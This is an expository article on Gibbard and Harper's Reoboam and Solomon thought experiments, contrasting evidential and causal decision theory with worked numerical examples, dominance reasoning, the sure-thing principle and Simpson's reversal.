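# The Reoboam Case in Gibbard and Harper's "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility"

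## Two ways to compute expected utility, and the case of Solomon

The Reoboam case is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. Allan Gibbard and William Harper presented it in their 1978 paper "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility". In the story, harsh rule helps cause revolt, but harshness is also a sign of the kind of king whose subjects stay loyal, so a king who looked only at the record of past reigns would not see the danger. Gibbard and Harper paired it with a story about King Solomon, in which an act is a sign of coming revolt but does not cause it.

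The paper is part of a dispute over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take a closed box, or take both that box and an open one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that the million is inside, but it cannot cause the million to be there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter to David Lewis to deal with the problem by changing the probabilities used to calculate expected utility. Gibbard and Harper developed and published the proposal.

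Gibbard and Harper (1976) circulated a draft under the same title in January 1976, as a Northwestern University discussion paper. The published version appeared in 1978 in the collection *Foundations and Applications of Decision Theory*. Gibbard's curriculum vitae (2013) lists a 1981 reprint in *Ifs* and two revised versions, in anthologies of 1985 and 1988.

### Acts, states and two readings of "if"

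People are rarely sure what will follow from a decision, so decision theorists score each act by its expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. An act is something the person can choose to do. A state is a way the world might be that, together with the act, fixes the outcome. In the stories about kings, the states are usually revolt and no revolt, and an outcome combines an act and a state, such as ruling harshly and facing a revolt.

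The probabilities in the average have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so does not study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. He needs the probability of passing *if he studies*, and there are two ways to understand that "if".

One way is to use a conditional probability. The probability of S given A, written P(S|A), is P(A and S) divided by P(A), or the share of the agent's probability for A in which S also holds. It reflects any evidence A provides about S, whether or not A has a causal influence on S. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80 percent of the time or one that lands heads 20 percent of the time. Before any tosses, the probability of heads on the second toss is 0.5. Given heads on the first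 toss, it is 0.68, because the first result makes it more likely that the coin favors heads, even though the first toss has no effect on how the coin lands the second time.

The other way uses a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if I were to do A, S would happen", which Gibbard and Harper write A □→ S. (The name is slightly misleading, since the agent may well do A.) The reprint, Gibbard and Harper (1981), opens with the claim that a person facing a major decision rationally asks, of each act, what would happen if he performed it. Counterfactuals answer that question. On Stalnaker and Lewis's account, A □→ S is true, roughly, when S holds in the possible world most like the actual one among those where the agent does A.

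As Dorst (2013) points out in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Gibbard and Harper simplify by assuming that there is always exactly one such closest world. Either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is therefore true, and their probabilities add up to one. This assumption can be questioned, because if nobody tosses a coin, it may be true neither that it would have landed heads nor that it would have landed tails. Brian Skyrms and Lewis later built versions of the theory that avoid this difficulty by not using probabilities of counterfactuals.

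Gibbard and Harper also need a reading of counterfactuals that excludes reasoning backwards from an act to whatever must have come before it. This restriction matters a good deal for the stories about kings. People do sometimes read counterfactuals backwards. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about sleeping a full eight hours. It seems true that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. On that reading, it might also be true that if Solomon were to act unjustly, he would have been a bad sort of king all along, and the counterfactuals would then carry much the same information as the conditional probabilities. It is doubtful that ordinary English always excludes the backward reading, but as *Two-boxing is irrational* grants, Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they need for their formula.

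### The two formulas

With two kinds of probability there are two averages. Let D be the value of an outcome, which Gibbard and Harper call its desirability. Evidential expected utility is

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) · D(A and S)

and causal expected utility is

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) · D(A and S),

where the sum runs over the states. V measures how welcome the news would be that one is going to do A. U measures how good a result one can expect A to bring about. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), is the view that one should choose the act with the highest V. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the highest U, and Gibbard and Harper defend it.

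In most everyday decisions the two formulas give the same advice. The student should study on either of them, because studying both causes a pass and is evidence of one. A short result in the third section of the paper makes it possible to say exactly when they can differ. Fusco (2022), in *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma*, explains it as follows. Every world is closest to itself, so in a world where the agent does A, the counterfactual A □→ S is true exactly when S is. Hence

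P(A □→ S | A) = P(S|A).

The right-hand side is the probability used in V, and the left-hand side is the probability used in U after updating on the news that the agent does A. If that news doesn't change the probabilities of the counterfactuals, V and U are equal. They can differ only if doing A is evidence about what A would lead to, as it is for Gibbard and Harper's Solomon.

### Solomon's choice

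Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. As Yudkowsky (2010) retells the case in *Timeless Decision Theory*, rulers are either charismatic or uncharismatic. Uncharismatic rulers often send for other people's spouses, and their subjects frequently overthrow them. Both are rare among charismatic rulers. But Solomon knows that these injustices don't cause the revolts. Uncharismatic rulers are overthrown because of their "sneaky and ignoble bearing", which they have whether or not they send for anyone. Charisma is a fixed trait, and Solomon does not know whether he has it.

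The conflict is easier to see with numbers, though these are not Gibbard and Harper's. Suppose keeping the throne is worth 100 to Solomon, losing it is worth 0, and sending for the woman adds 10 either way. A charismatic king faces a revolt with probability 0.1 and an uncharismatic king with probability 0.6. Solomon initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to his having charisma. The probability that he has it is 0.2 given that he sends for her and 0.8 given that he abstains.

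For V he needs the probability of revolt given each act:

P(revolt | send) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5

P(revolt | abstain) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2

The two values of V are then

V(send) = 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 10 = 60

V(abstain) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

and evidential decision theory favors abstaining.

For U he needs the probability that a revolt would come if he sent, and the probability that one would come if he abstained. Gibbard and Harper define a state S as causally independent of the choice between A and B when it would obtain under one exactly when it would obtain under the other, that is, when (A □→ S) ↔ (B □→ S). Revolt meets this condition, because nothing Solomon does about the woman affects it. Now suppose that he will in fact send. Then "if I sent, there would be a revolt" is true just in case there is going to be a revolt, and by causal independence "if I abstained,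 there would be a revolt" is true in the same circumstances. The argument runs the same way if he will in fact abstain. So both counterfactuals have the same probability as revolt itself, which is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. This gives

U(send) = 0.65 × 110 + 0.35 × 10 = 75

U(abstain) = 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 0 = 65

and causal decision theory favors sending.

It helps to work out separately what each act is worth to each type of king.

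| Act | Worth to a charismatic king | Worth to an uncharismatic king | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 100 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Abstain | 90 | 40 | 80 | 65 |

Sending for the woman is worth 10 more than abstaining, whether or not the king has charisma. U gives charisma and its absence a weight of 0.5 each for both acts, so the U of sending is also 10 higher. V gives charisma a weight of 0.2 and its absence 0.8 for sending, and the reverse for abstaining. In effect, V compares a king who sends and probably lacks charisma with a king who abstains and probably has it, and most of the difference between them has nothing to do with the woman.

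A weaker correlation would also produce the conflict. Solomon values the woman a tenth as much as the throne, so V is higher for abstaining whenever the probability of revolt given sending exceeds the probability given abstaining by more than 0.1. With these revolt rates, this requires the probability of charisma to differ by more than 0.2 between the two acts. In the example it differs by 0.6.

The argument for following U here is that abstaining would give Solomon a reassuring sign about his reign without making it any safer, and he would give up something he wanted. The wrong done to the woman and her husband counts in the calculation only as evidence of Solomon's character. A king who minded the injustice for its own sake would put different values into D, and both formulas might then favor abstaining.

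Readers who still feel that Solomon runs a risk by sending may be relying on a real-life belief that such deeds can affect whether a ruler is overthrown. Yudkowsky drops the royal setting because that belief is hard to set aside on instruction. He uses an imaginary gene instead, which makes people both chew gum and die of throat abscesses.

Gibbard and Harper say in passing that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Solomon's. Sending corresponds to taking both boxes, and the king's character corresponds to the prediction already made. Yudkowsky disputes the parallel because an agent who firmly resolved, before the prediction, to take one box would cause the predictor to fill that box. A chewer who swears off gum does not change the gene, and a resolution to act justly would likewise not change Solomon's charisma. But this difference concerns what an agent should do before the prediction,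 and once the boxes are full or empty, U applies to both problems in the same way.

### What Solomon's case leaves out

Solomon's case tests the two formulas for only one kind of error. Sending is correlated with revolt but has no influence on it, so V can err here only by treating a mere sign of revolt as a danger. The case doesn't show whether V can also miss a real danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causation entails correlation, though not the reverse. If that always held, an agent who relied on conditional probabilities might credit his acts with effects they do not have, but he would never overlook an effect they do have.

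The gum example gives some reason to doubt it. In Yudkowsky's table, 89 percent of chewers with the gene die, compared with 99 percent of non-chewers with the gene. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Gum therefore protects both groups, yet chewers as a whole die far more often because most of them carry the gene. (The story's overall rates, 90 percent for chewers and 10 percent for everyone else, do not fit the table, since no mixture of 89 and 8 averages 90. But if nine in ten chewers and one in ten abstainers carry the gene, about 81 percent of chewers and 20 percent of abstainers die.) Chewing is thus correlated with death even though it helps prevent it. If the link between the gene and chewing were weaker by the right amount, chewers and abstainers would die at the same rate, although gum would still protect everyone who chewed it. Changing the strength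 of the correlation in Solomon's case could not produce such a case, because his act has no influence on revolt.

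## Reoboam's choice and what each theory tells him

In Gibbard and Harper's paper, Reoboam's choice, unlike Solomon's, affects whether his subjects revolt. Reoboam, whom most English Bibles call Rehoboam, is Solomon's son and successor, and the thought experiment borrows the decision he faces in 1 Kings 12.

### The biblical story

When Reoboam came to the throne, an assembly of elders asked him to relieve the people of the burdens Solomon had laid on them. According to Bible Gateway's *Rehoboam*, they hinted that their allegiance depended on his answer, but they had not come to rebel. The older advisers, who had served Solomon, recommended concessions. The younger ones, who had grown up with the new king, told him to show no weakness and demand even more. He followed the younger advisers' advice, and the northern tribes then rejected his rule. The Alabama Baptist's *1 Kings 12:3–8, 16–18,22–24*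 recounts that they stoned the official in charge of forced labor and that Reoboam fled to Jerusalem with only Judah left to him.

The north also had older grievances, including a long rivalry with the south, so a kinder answer might not have saved the kingdom. But the harsh answer made a revolt more likely, which is all the thought experiment needs from the Bible. Gibbard and Harper added the idea that harshness is also a sign of charisma.

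### How charisma hides the danger

The details of the case here are a reconstruction, and the numbers are not Gibbard and Harper's. Reoboam has to choose between ruling harshly and ruling kindly. Harsh rule would bring him more taxes and more labor, but he cares much more about keeping his throne. He believes three things about kings:

- Harsh rule provokes revolt, whatever sort of king practices it.
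- Charisma makes revolt less likely. As in Solomon's story, it is a fixed trait, and Reoboam doesn't know whether he has it.
- Charismatic kings are more often harsh than uncharismatic ones, perhaps because they are confident that their subjects will put up with it.

Charisma makes Solomon less likely to send for the woman, but it makes Reoboam more likely to be harsh. Harsh rule also has a causal effect on revolt, whereas sending for the woman has none.

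Suppose that a charismatic king faces a revolt with probability 0.4 if he rules harshly and 0.1 if he rules kindly. For an uncharismatic king the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Harshness therefore adds 0.3 to the danger for either type. Suppose also that the probability of charisma is 0.8 given harshness and 0.2 given kindness, and that Reoboam starts out thinking it equally likely that he has charisma and that he lacks it. A record of 1,000 past reigns that matched these probabilities would look like this:

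| Type of king | Rule | Reigns | Revolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charismatic | Harsh | 400 | 160 |
| Charismatic | Kind | 100 | 10 |
| Uncharismatic | Harsh | 100 | 90 |
| Uncharismatic | Kind | 400 | 240 |

Harsh kings faced 250 revolts in 500 reigns, and so did kind kings, so these totals show no connection between harshness and revolt. Yet harshness made revolt more likely for every king who practiced it. This effect doesn't appear in the totals because most of the harsh kings had charisma to protect them and most of the kind kings did not.

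The share of kings with charisma is 0.6 higher among harsh kings than among kind ones. Charisma lowers the probability of revolt by 0.5, so this difference lowers the revolt rate among harsh kings by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Harshness itself raises the rate by 0.3, so the two effects cancel.

If the 500 harsh kings had been kind, they could have expected 400 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.6 = 100 revolts instead of 250. If the 500 kind kings had been harsh, they could have expected 100 × 0.4 + 400 × 0.9 = 400.

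An act can thus help cause a revolt even if the two are uncorrelated across all kings. Harshness and revolt are correlated within each group, charismatic and uncharismatic, but Reoboam doesn't know whether he is charismatic, so he can't tell which half of the table applies to him.

The third link has to make harshness a sign of charisma for the record to hide the harm that harshness does. If harshness were instead a sign that a king lacked charisma, with the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 reversed, revolt would have a probability of 0.8 given harshness and 0.2 given kindness. The record would then exaggerate the danger of harsh rule, and both theories would recommend kindness.

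### The evidential calculation

Let keeping the throne be worth 100 and losing it 0, as for Solomon, and let harsh rule add 10 in either case. For V, Reoboam needs the probability of revolt given each act:

P(revolt | harsh) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5

P(revolt | kind) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5

The values of V are therefore

V(harsh) = 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 10 = 60

V(kind) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

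and evidential decision theory favors harshness. Since the danger of revolt looks the same either way, the extra 10 decides the matter.

Even if Reoboam knows that harsh rule provokes revolt, believes all three claims about kings, and has the table of past reigns in front of him, V is still 60 and 50. The formula uses the probability of revolt given harshness, but not his reasons for assigning that probability. Harper (2022) makes the same complaint in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, about a smoker who believes that a single underlying condition causes both smoking and cancer. Once the conditional probabilities are set, her beliefs about causes make no further difference to the evidential theory's advice. The theory therefore advises her against a harmless pleasure, and it recommends that Reoboam do something he knows to be dangerous.

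V is higher for harshness because Reoboam would, on balance, be pleased to learn that he was going to rule harshly. He would be sorry to learn that he was about to provoke his subjects, but he would also have evidence that he was the sort of king they tolerate. These two considerations exactly cancel in his estimate of the chance of revolt, so the extra taxes and labor make the news good overall.

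### The causal calculation

To calculate U, Reoboam needs the probability that the people would revolt if he were harsh and the probability that they would revolt if he were kind. Solomon could use the plain probability of revolt for both of his acts, because revolt was causally independent of his choice. Reoboam can't, because the people may be such that they would revolt if he were harsh but not if he were kind. The two counterfactuals can therefore differ in truth value, so revolt fails Gibbard and Harper's test of causal independence.

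Dorst objects that a state can fail this test when no causal influence is present. Suppose today is a man's only chance ever to visit the zoo. If he goes, then it was true a year ago that he was one year away from going, and if he stays at home, it was not. The fact about last year varies with what he does today, though nothing he does today can cause it. This is a fair criticism of the test as a definition, but it doesn't affect Reoboam's case, where the harsh rule comes before the revolt and helps cause it.

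Among charismatic kings, a king's choice to be harsh is no further evidence about what harshness would lead to, because it is a sign only of charisma, which is already settled. The short result from the third section of Gibbard and Harper's paper therefore applies within this group: the probability that a charismatic king would face a revolt if he were harsh equals the probability of revolt given harshness and charisma, which is 0.4. The same reasoning gives 0.9 for uncharismatic kings.

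The second step is to average the two figures. Reoboam weights them by the probability that he has charisma, and he uses the probability he assigns before taking his own choice as evidence:

P(harsh □→ revolt) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

P(kind □→ revolt) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35

Harper gives the general form of this rule for the smoker, replacing charisma with her underlying condition. He also reports Brian Skyrms's argument that, in central cases, such averages match the probabilities of the counterfactuals. A causal decision theorist can therefore calculate with the averages without settling the disputed question of what makes a counterfactual true.

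The record of past reigns gives the same figures. If all 1,000 kings had been harsh, one would expect 650 revolts, made up of the 250 that the harsh kings faced and the 400 that the kind kings would have faced. If all had been kind, one would expect 100 + 250 = 350.

The values of U are

U(harsh) = 0.35 × 110 + 0.65 × 10 = 45

U(kind) = 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 0 = 65

and causal decision theory favors kindness. Harsh rule would gain Reoboam 10 and cost him 0.3 of his chance of keeping a throne worth 100, which leaves him 20 worse off. If he chose harshness because of the evidence it gives of charisma, he would be running a real risk for the sake of a sign. The sign can't protect him, since he has charisma already or will never have it.

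The gap of 20 does not depend on how likely Reoboam thinks it is that he has charisma, because harshness lowers the utility by the same amount whether or not he has it. If he noticed that he was strongly inclined to be harsh and therefore raised his probability of charisma to 0.8, U would still be lower for harshness, at 60, than for kindness, at 80.

Some cases in which an act is both a cause and a sign are less stable. Harper discusses one of Gibbard's, in which smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, which also makes them reckless enough to smoke. Someone who leans toward smoking gets evidence that it would harm him, and someone who leans against it gets evidence that he could smoke safely, so each inclination gives him a reason not to act on it.

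Reoboam's inclinations would also matter, though in the opposite way, if harshness did charismatic kings no harm, so that they faced a revolt with probability 0.1 however they ruled. At even odds of having charisma, kindness would still have the higher U, 65 to 60. But if Reoboam found himself leaning toward harshness and therefore raised his probability of having charisma to 0.8, harshness would have the higher U, 84 to 80. His inclination toward harshness would then have given him a reason to be harsh. The original case avoids this complication because harshness has the same effect on every king.

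### When the two theories disagree

It would be a remarkable coincidence if the effect of harshness and the evidence of charisma canceled exactly, and a reader might suspect that the case depends on it. It does not. Let x be the amount by which harshness raises the probability of revolt for either type of king, and leave the other numbers alone. The probability of revolt given harshness is then

0.8 × (0.1 + x) + 0.2 × (0.6 + x) = 0.2 + x

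while the probability given kindness is still 0.5. The probability that a revolt would come if Reoboam were harsh is 0.35 + x, and if he were kind it is still 0.35. Putting these into the formulas gives

V(harsh) = 90 − 100x and V(kind) = 50

U(harsh) = 75 − 100x and U(kind) = 65

V favors harshness when x is below 0.4, and U favors kindness when x is above 0.1, so the two theories recommend opposite choices when x is between 0.1 and 0.4.

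Exact cancellation, at x = 0.3, is one point in this range. The record is more misleading at x = 0.2, where harsh kings as a whole face revolt less often than kind ones, with a probability of 0.4 against 0.5, although harshness raises the danger for every king. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.) At x = 0.35, harsh kings do face more revolts, at 0.55 against 0.5. But this difference of 0.05 is much smaller than the real effect, and because harshness is worth a tenth as much as the throne, it still has the higher V. Reoboam can therefore go wrong by relying on a correlation that is in the right direction but too weak.

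When x is below 0.1, both theories recommend harshness, because the added danger is too small to outweigh what Reoboam gains. With these numbers, they never both recommend kindness. An uncharismatic king faces a revolt with probability 0.6 even when he is kind, so x cannot be more than 0.4, and at 0.4 the two acts have equal V. Between 0.1 and 0.4, Reoboam loses more by following V as harshness becomes more dangerous. Measured by U, the loss is 100x − 10, which approaches 30 as x approaches 0.4.

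The more strongly harshness indicates charisma, the wider the range of x over which the theories disagree. V favors kindness only if harshness raises the probability of revolt by 0.1 more than the evidence of charisma lowers it. In the example, the evidence lowers it by 0.3. If the probability of charisma were 0.6 given harshness and 0.4 given kindness, the evidence would lower it by only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the theories would disagree only if x were between 0.1 and 0.2. If harshness were no sign of charisma, they would never disagree.

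### The two kings compared

Decision theorists usually require the states in a decision problem to be independent of the acts, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split between evidential and causal decision theory to the kind of independence each requires. Evidential decision theory requires probabilistic independence, meaning that each state has the same probability given any of the acts, while causal decision theory requires causal independence. Revolt is causally but not probabilistically independent of Solomon's choice, whereas in the version of Reoboam's case with exact cancellation, it is probabilistically but not causally independent of his.

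If U is the right guide, evidential decision theory makes Solomon too cautious and Reoboam too bold, so a general policy of more or less caution would not correct its advice in both cases.

| | Solomon | Reoboam |
|---|---|---|
| Act that might seem risky | Sending for the woman | Ruling harshly |
| Is the act correlated with revolt? | Yes (0.5 against 0.2) | No (0.5 either way) |
| Does the act influence revolt? | No | Yes (it adds 0.3) |
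| Advice of evidential decision theory | Abstain (V is 80 against 60) | Rule harshly (V is 60 against 50) |
| Advice of causal decision theory | Send (U is 75 against 65) | Rule kindly (U is 65 against 45) |

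## What the case shows about dominance and the sure-thing principle

Reoboam could also argue for harshness without estimating any probabilities. Whether or not the people are going to revolt, he is better off having collected the extra taxes and labor, so he should be harsh. This is an argument from dominance, since one act dominates another if its outcome is better in every state. The student who decided not to study reasoned the same way.

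### Savage's businessman

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defense of such reasoning in 1954. In his example, which Pearl (2016) quotes in full in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, a businessman is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would, so he buys without waiting for the result. Savage's sure-thing principle generalizes this reasoning. If a person would prefer one act to another knowing that an event obtains, and would also prefer it knowing that the event does not, he should prefer it when he doesn't know. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision outside logic wins such ready agreement.

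Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) explain in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage left the sure-thing principle informal and used it to motivate two of his formal postulates, P2 and P3. According to P2, if two acts have the same outcome whenever an event fails to occur, the choice between them should not depend on what that shared outcome is. Most decision theorists now call P2 the "sure-thing principle". But P2 compares two pairs of acts, while the businessman in Savage's story chooses between only two acts, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) concludes that the story better illustrates dominance. Reoboam's argument has the same form as the businessman's, so the informal principle is the relevant one here.

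In Savage's formula for expected utility, each state has the same probability whichever act the agent chooses. This fits the businessman's case because one purchase will not change the outcome of a presidential election. Jeffrey (1982) argued in *The Sure Thing Principle* that the principle is acceptable only with a suitable qualification. In his example, as Pearl reports it, the election is for mayor instead, and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city.

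Suppose a Republican mayor is worth 100 to the businessman, a Democratic mayor is worth 0, and owning the property adds 10 either way. If buying raises the Democrat's chances by 0.3, it lowers his expected payoff from the election by 30 and gains him only 10 from the property. He would therefore be wrong to buy before the election, even though he would be right to buy after it, whoever had won. His choice if he knew the winner is a poor guide to what he should do beforehand, because buying then affects who wins.

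Jeffrey's remedy was to restrict the principle to states that are independent of the acts. This restriction rules out both the purchase before the mayoral election and the student's argument, but "independent" can mean two things.

### Two versions of the principle

Reoboam's outcomes have these values:

| Act | Revolt | No revolt |
|---|---|---|
| Rule harshly | 10 | 110 |
| Rule kindly | 0 | 100 |

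Harshness is better by 10 in both columns. Whether this gives Reoboam a reason to be harsh depends on the kind of independence that the sure-thing principle requires.

On the probabilistic version, dominance reasoning is sound when the probability of each state is the same given either act. The probability of revolt is 0.5 given harshness and 0.5 given kindness, so the condition is met and dominance reasoning supports harshness.

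The causal version requires the states to pass Gibbard and Harper's test of causal independence. Revolt fails that test because harshness can provoke it, so the causal version does not apply to this table. This removes the argument for harshness without providing one for kindness, so Reoboam has to calculate U or find a better way to divide the states.

Each theory obeys its own version. Suppose that A dominates B. If P(S|A) = P(S|B) for every state, then

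V(A) − V(B) = Σ P(S|A) · [D(A and S) − D(B and S)],

and if P(A □→ S) = P(B □→ S) for every state, then

U(A) − U(B) = Σ P(A □→ S) · [D(A and S) − D(B and S)].

Every difference in square brackets is positive, so both sums are positive and A ranks higher. The proof works because the two acts have the same weights. In Reoboam's case, the two acts have the same weights in V, and harshness has the higher V by exactly 10. Their weights in U differ, since the probability that a revolt would come is 0.65 if he is harsh and 0.35 if he is kind.

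Causal independence guarantees equal weights in U, but the proof requires only the equal weights. Suppose the people are equally likely to be in one of two moods. In the first they would revolt only against a harsh king, and in the second only against a kind one. Whether they revolt then depends on how Reoboam rules, so revolt is not causally independent of his choice. Yet the probability that they would revolt is 0.5 whichever way he rules, and U is 60 for harshness and 50 for kindness, in agreement with the dominance argument. A causal decision theorist can therefore use the sure-thing principle whenever the probabilities of the counterfactuals are the same for each act.

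Solomon's case reverses the pattern. His table has the same four numbers in the same cells as Reoboam's, with sending for the woman in place of harshness and abstaining in place of kindness. Revolt is causally independent of his choice but not probabilistically independent of it, so the causal version supports sending for her and the probabilistic version does not apply. Because the tables match, a rule based only on the values of the outcomes could not allow dominance reasoning for Solomon and reject it for Reoboam.

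### Dividing the states by charisma

Reoboam can also divide the possibilities by whether he has charisma. Charisma and his choice together do not determine whether there will be a revolt, so each entry in the new table is an average weighted by the revolt rates for that type of king. For example, a harsh charismatic king keeps his throne with probability 0.6, so harshness is worth 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 10 = 70 to him.

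| Act | Charismatic | Uncharismatic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule harshly | 70 | 20 |
| Rule kindly | 90 | 40 |

Kindness is better by 20 in both columns of the table that divides the states by whether Reoboam has charisma, while harshness is better in both columns of the table that divides them by whether there is a revolt. Without any restriction on the states, the sure-thing principle would imply that he should be both kind and harsh. Some restriction is therefore unavoidable, and the two versions of the principle apply to different tables.

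| King | States | Dominant act | Probabilistically independent of the act? | Causally independent of the act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon | Revolt or not | Send | No | Yes |
| Solomon | Charisma or not | Send | No | Yes |
| Reoboam | Revolt or not | Rule harshly | Yes | No |
| Reoboam | Charisma or not | Rule kindly | No | Yes |

Nothing Reoboam does can give him charisma or take it away, so the causal version applies to the second division and recommends kindness. The probabilistic version doesn't apply, because the probability of charisma is 0.8 given harshness and 0.2 given kindness. V still favors harshness:

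V(harsh) = 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60

V(kind) = 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50

These totals are the same as before because V does not depend on how one divides the states, as long as the probabilities are conditional on the act. The division does affect which act dominates.

To calculate U, Reoboam weights charisma and its absence at 0.5 each under both acts, which gives 45 for harshness and 65 for kindness. David Lewis built his version of causal decision theory on calculations of this kind. As Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis averaged the value of an act over "dependency hypotheses", complete accounts of how the things an agent cares about depend on what he does, weighting each by the agent's unconditional probability for it. Lewis noted that these hypotheses are causally independent of the act but need not be probabilistically independent of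 it. Charisma plays the role of a dependency hypothesis for Reoboam, since it determines how likely a revolt would be under either kind of rule.

### Simpson's reversal

Kindness is better for both charismatic and uncharismatic kings, yet harsh kings do better on average than kind ones. This is a Simpson's reversal, in which a trend holds in every subgroup but reverses in the whole population. In the earlier record of 1,000 reigns, revolt was equally common under harsh and kind kings, so the reversal is only in how well the kings fared. Harsh kings averaged 60 and kind kings 50, because four in five harsh kings had charisma and only one in five kind kings did.

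Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning, argues that people find such reversals paradoxical because they read them as claims about what an action would do. No drug could be bad for men, bad for women and good for people in general. But records can show that patients who took a drug did better overall and worse within each sex, because the two sexes may have taken it at different rates. Similarly, the records of past kings can favor harshness even though harshness was bad for both types of king.

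A guessing game that Pearl takes from the mathematician Colin Blyth helps to show where V goes wrong, if it does. Blyth's player chooses one of two groups, draws a case from it at random, and bets on how the case turned out. Suppose that a player instead chooses between harsh and kind reigns, draws a past reign at random from that group, and receives whatever it was worth to its king. If he knew that the king he was going to draw had charisma, he would prefer a kind reign, worth 90, to a harsh one, worth 70. If he knew that the king lacked charisma, he would still prefer a kind reign, worth 40, to a harsh one, worth 20. But if he knows neither, he should draw from the harsh reigns, which are worth 60 on average, compared with 50 for the kind ones.

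The player is right to violate the sure-thing principle as Savage stated it, because his choice of group affects whether the king he draws from the record has charisma. The probability is 0.8 for one group and 0.2 for the other. Maximizing V would lead Reoboam to the same choice as the player. But Reoboam already has charisma or lacks it, and choosing harshness does not affect whether he has it.

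An evidential decision theorist can reply that V measures how good the news of an act would be, and that the differing weights are correct for that purpose. Dominance alone therefore can't settle the dispute, since each theory obeys its own version of the principle. But a difference between the two tables favors the causal side. If Reoboam learned whether he had charisma, his choice would give him no further evidence about it, and V and U would both recommend kindness, whatever he had learned. In this respect he is like Savage's businessman, whose choice has no influence on the fact he is unsure about and who would do the same thing whichever way it turned out. In the argument for harshness, Reoboam instead imagines learning whether there will be a revolt, which his own choice helps determine.

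### Pearl's restriction

Pearl thinks Jeffrey's restriction excludes too much. In many medical records, for instance, people with a certain level of education are more likely to seek a treatment. Because education and treatment are statistically dependent, Jeffrey's restriction would forbid dominance reasoning about the treatment within educational groups, although taking it doesn't change anyone's education. Pearl argues that we need to exclude only states that depend *causally* on the act. He credits Gibbard and Harper with first noticing the distinction between causal and statistical dependence, and says Jeffrey could not draw it because he wanted to work with probability theory alone.

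Solomon's case supports Pearl's complaint, since a probabilistic restriction blocks a dominance argument that a causal decision theorist regards as sound. In Reoboam's case, the restriction instead admits an argument that it should exclude, because harshness is evidence of charisma, and this evidence offsets the influence of harshness on revolt. The same problem could arise for Jeffrey's businessman if he tended to buy when the Republican was already ahead. If this tendency exactly offset the help his purchase gave the Democrat, the winner would be probabilistically independent of the purchase, and Jeffrey's restriction would no longer block the faulty dominance argument.

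The probabilistic version of the sure-thing principle applies to Reoboam's first table only if the effect of harshness and the evidence of charisma cancel exactly. The two versions therefore conflict over that table only in this case, while V and U conflict across a range of cases.

Pearl writes his own condition as

P(B|do(f)) = P(B|do(g)),

where f and g are acts and B is the event that the agent is unsure about. The "do" marks a deliberate action, as opposed to the mere observation that someone acted in that way. P(revolt|do(harsh)) is the probability of revolt if Reoboam sets his policy to harshness, leaving out whatever the choice might reveal about him. In his case this is the causal probability already calculated, 0.65, while P(revolt|do(kind)) is 0.35. The condition fails, and the first table gives him no reason to be harsh. For charisma both sides are 0.5, so the condition holds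 and the second table gives him a reason to be kind.

Pearl's condition, like the equal weights in U, concerns only the overall probabilities. It allows an act to change which cases fall under B as long as the proportion stays the same. When the proportion changes, an act can improve the average in every group without improving the overall average. In Pearl's medical example, better detection moves people with mild illness from the healthy group to the sick one, and life expectancy seems to rise in both groups although nobody lives longer.

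Reoboam's first table works in a similar way. If all 1,000 past kings had been harsh instead of kind, a reign with a revolt would have been worth 10 instead of 0, and a reign without one would have been worth 110 instead of 100. But 300 more reigns would have ended in revolt, so the average value would have fallen from 65 to 45.

### Newcomb's problem with different states

The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem divides the states by what the closed box contains. Whether it holds the million or nothing, taking both yields $1,000 more. The contents are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice, as the states are in Solomon's case.

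Dorst denies that the contents of the opaque box pass Gibbard and Harper's test. If the predictor is right in every possible world close to the actual one, then the box is full in the closest world where the agent takes only that box, and empty in the closest world where he takes both. One of the two counterfactuals about the million is then true and the other false, and U favors taking one box.

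The argument depends on letting the prediction vary with the choice. According to Gallow, causal decision theorists need counterfactuals that hold fixed everything except the choice and what it influences, and on that reading the box's contents stay the same whatever is chosen. Reoboam's charisma must also be held fixed. If the closest world where he ruled kindly were one where he had always lacked charisma, his charisma would no longer count as causally independent of his choice under the test.

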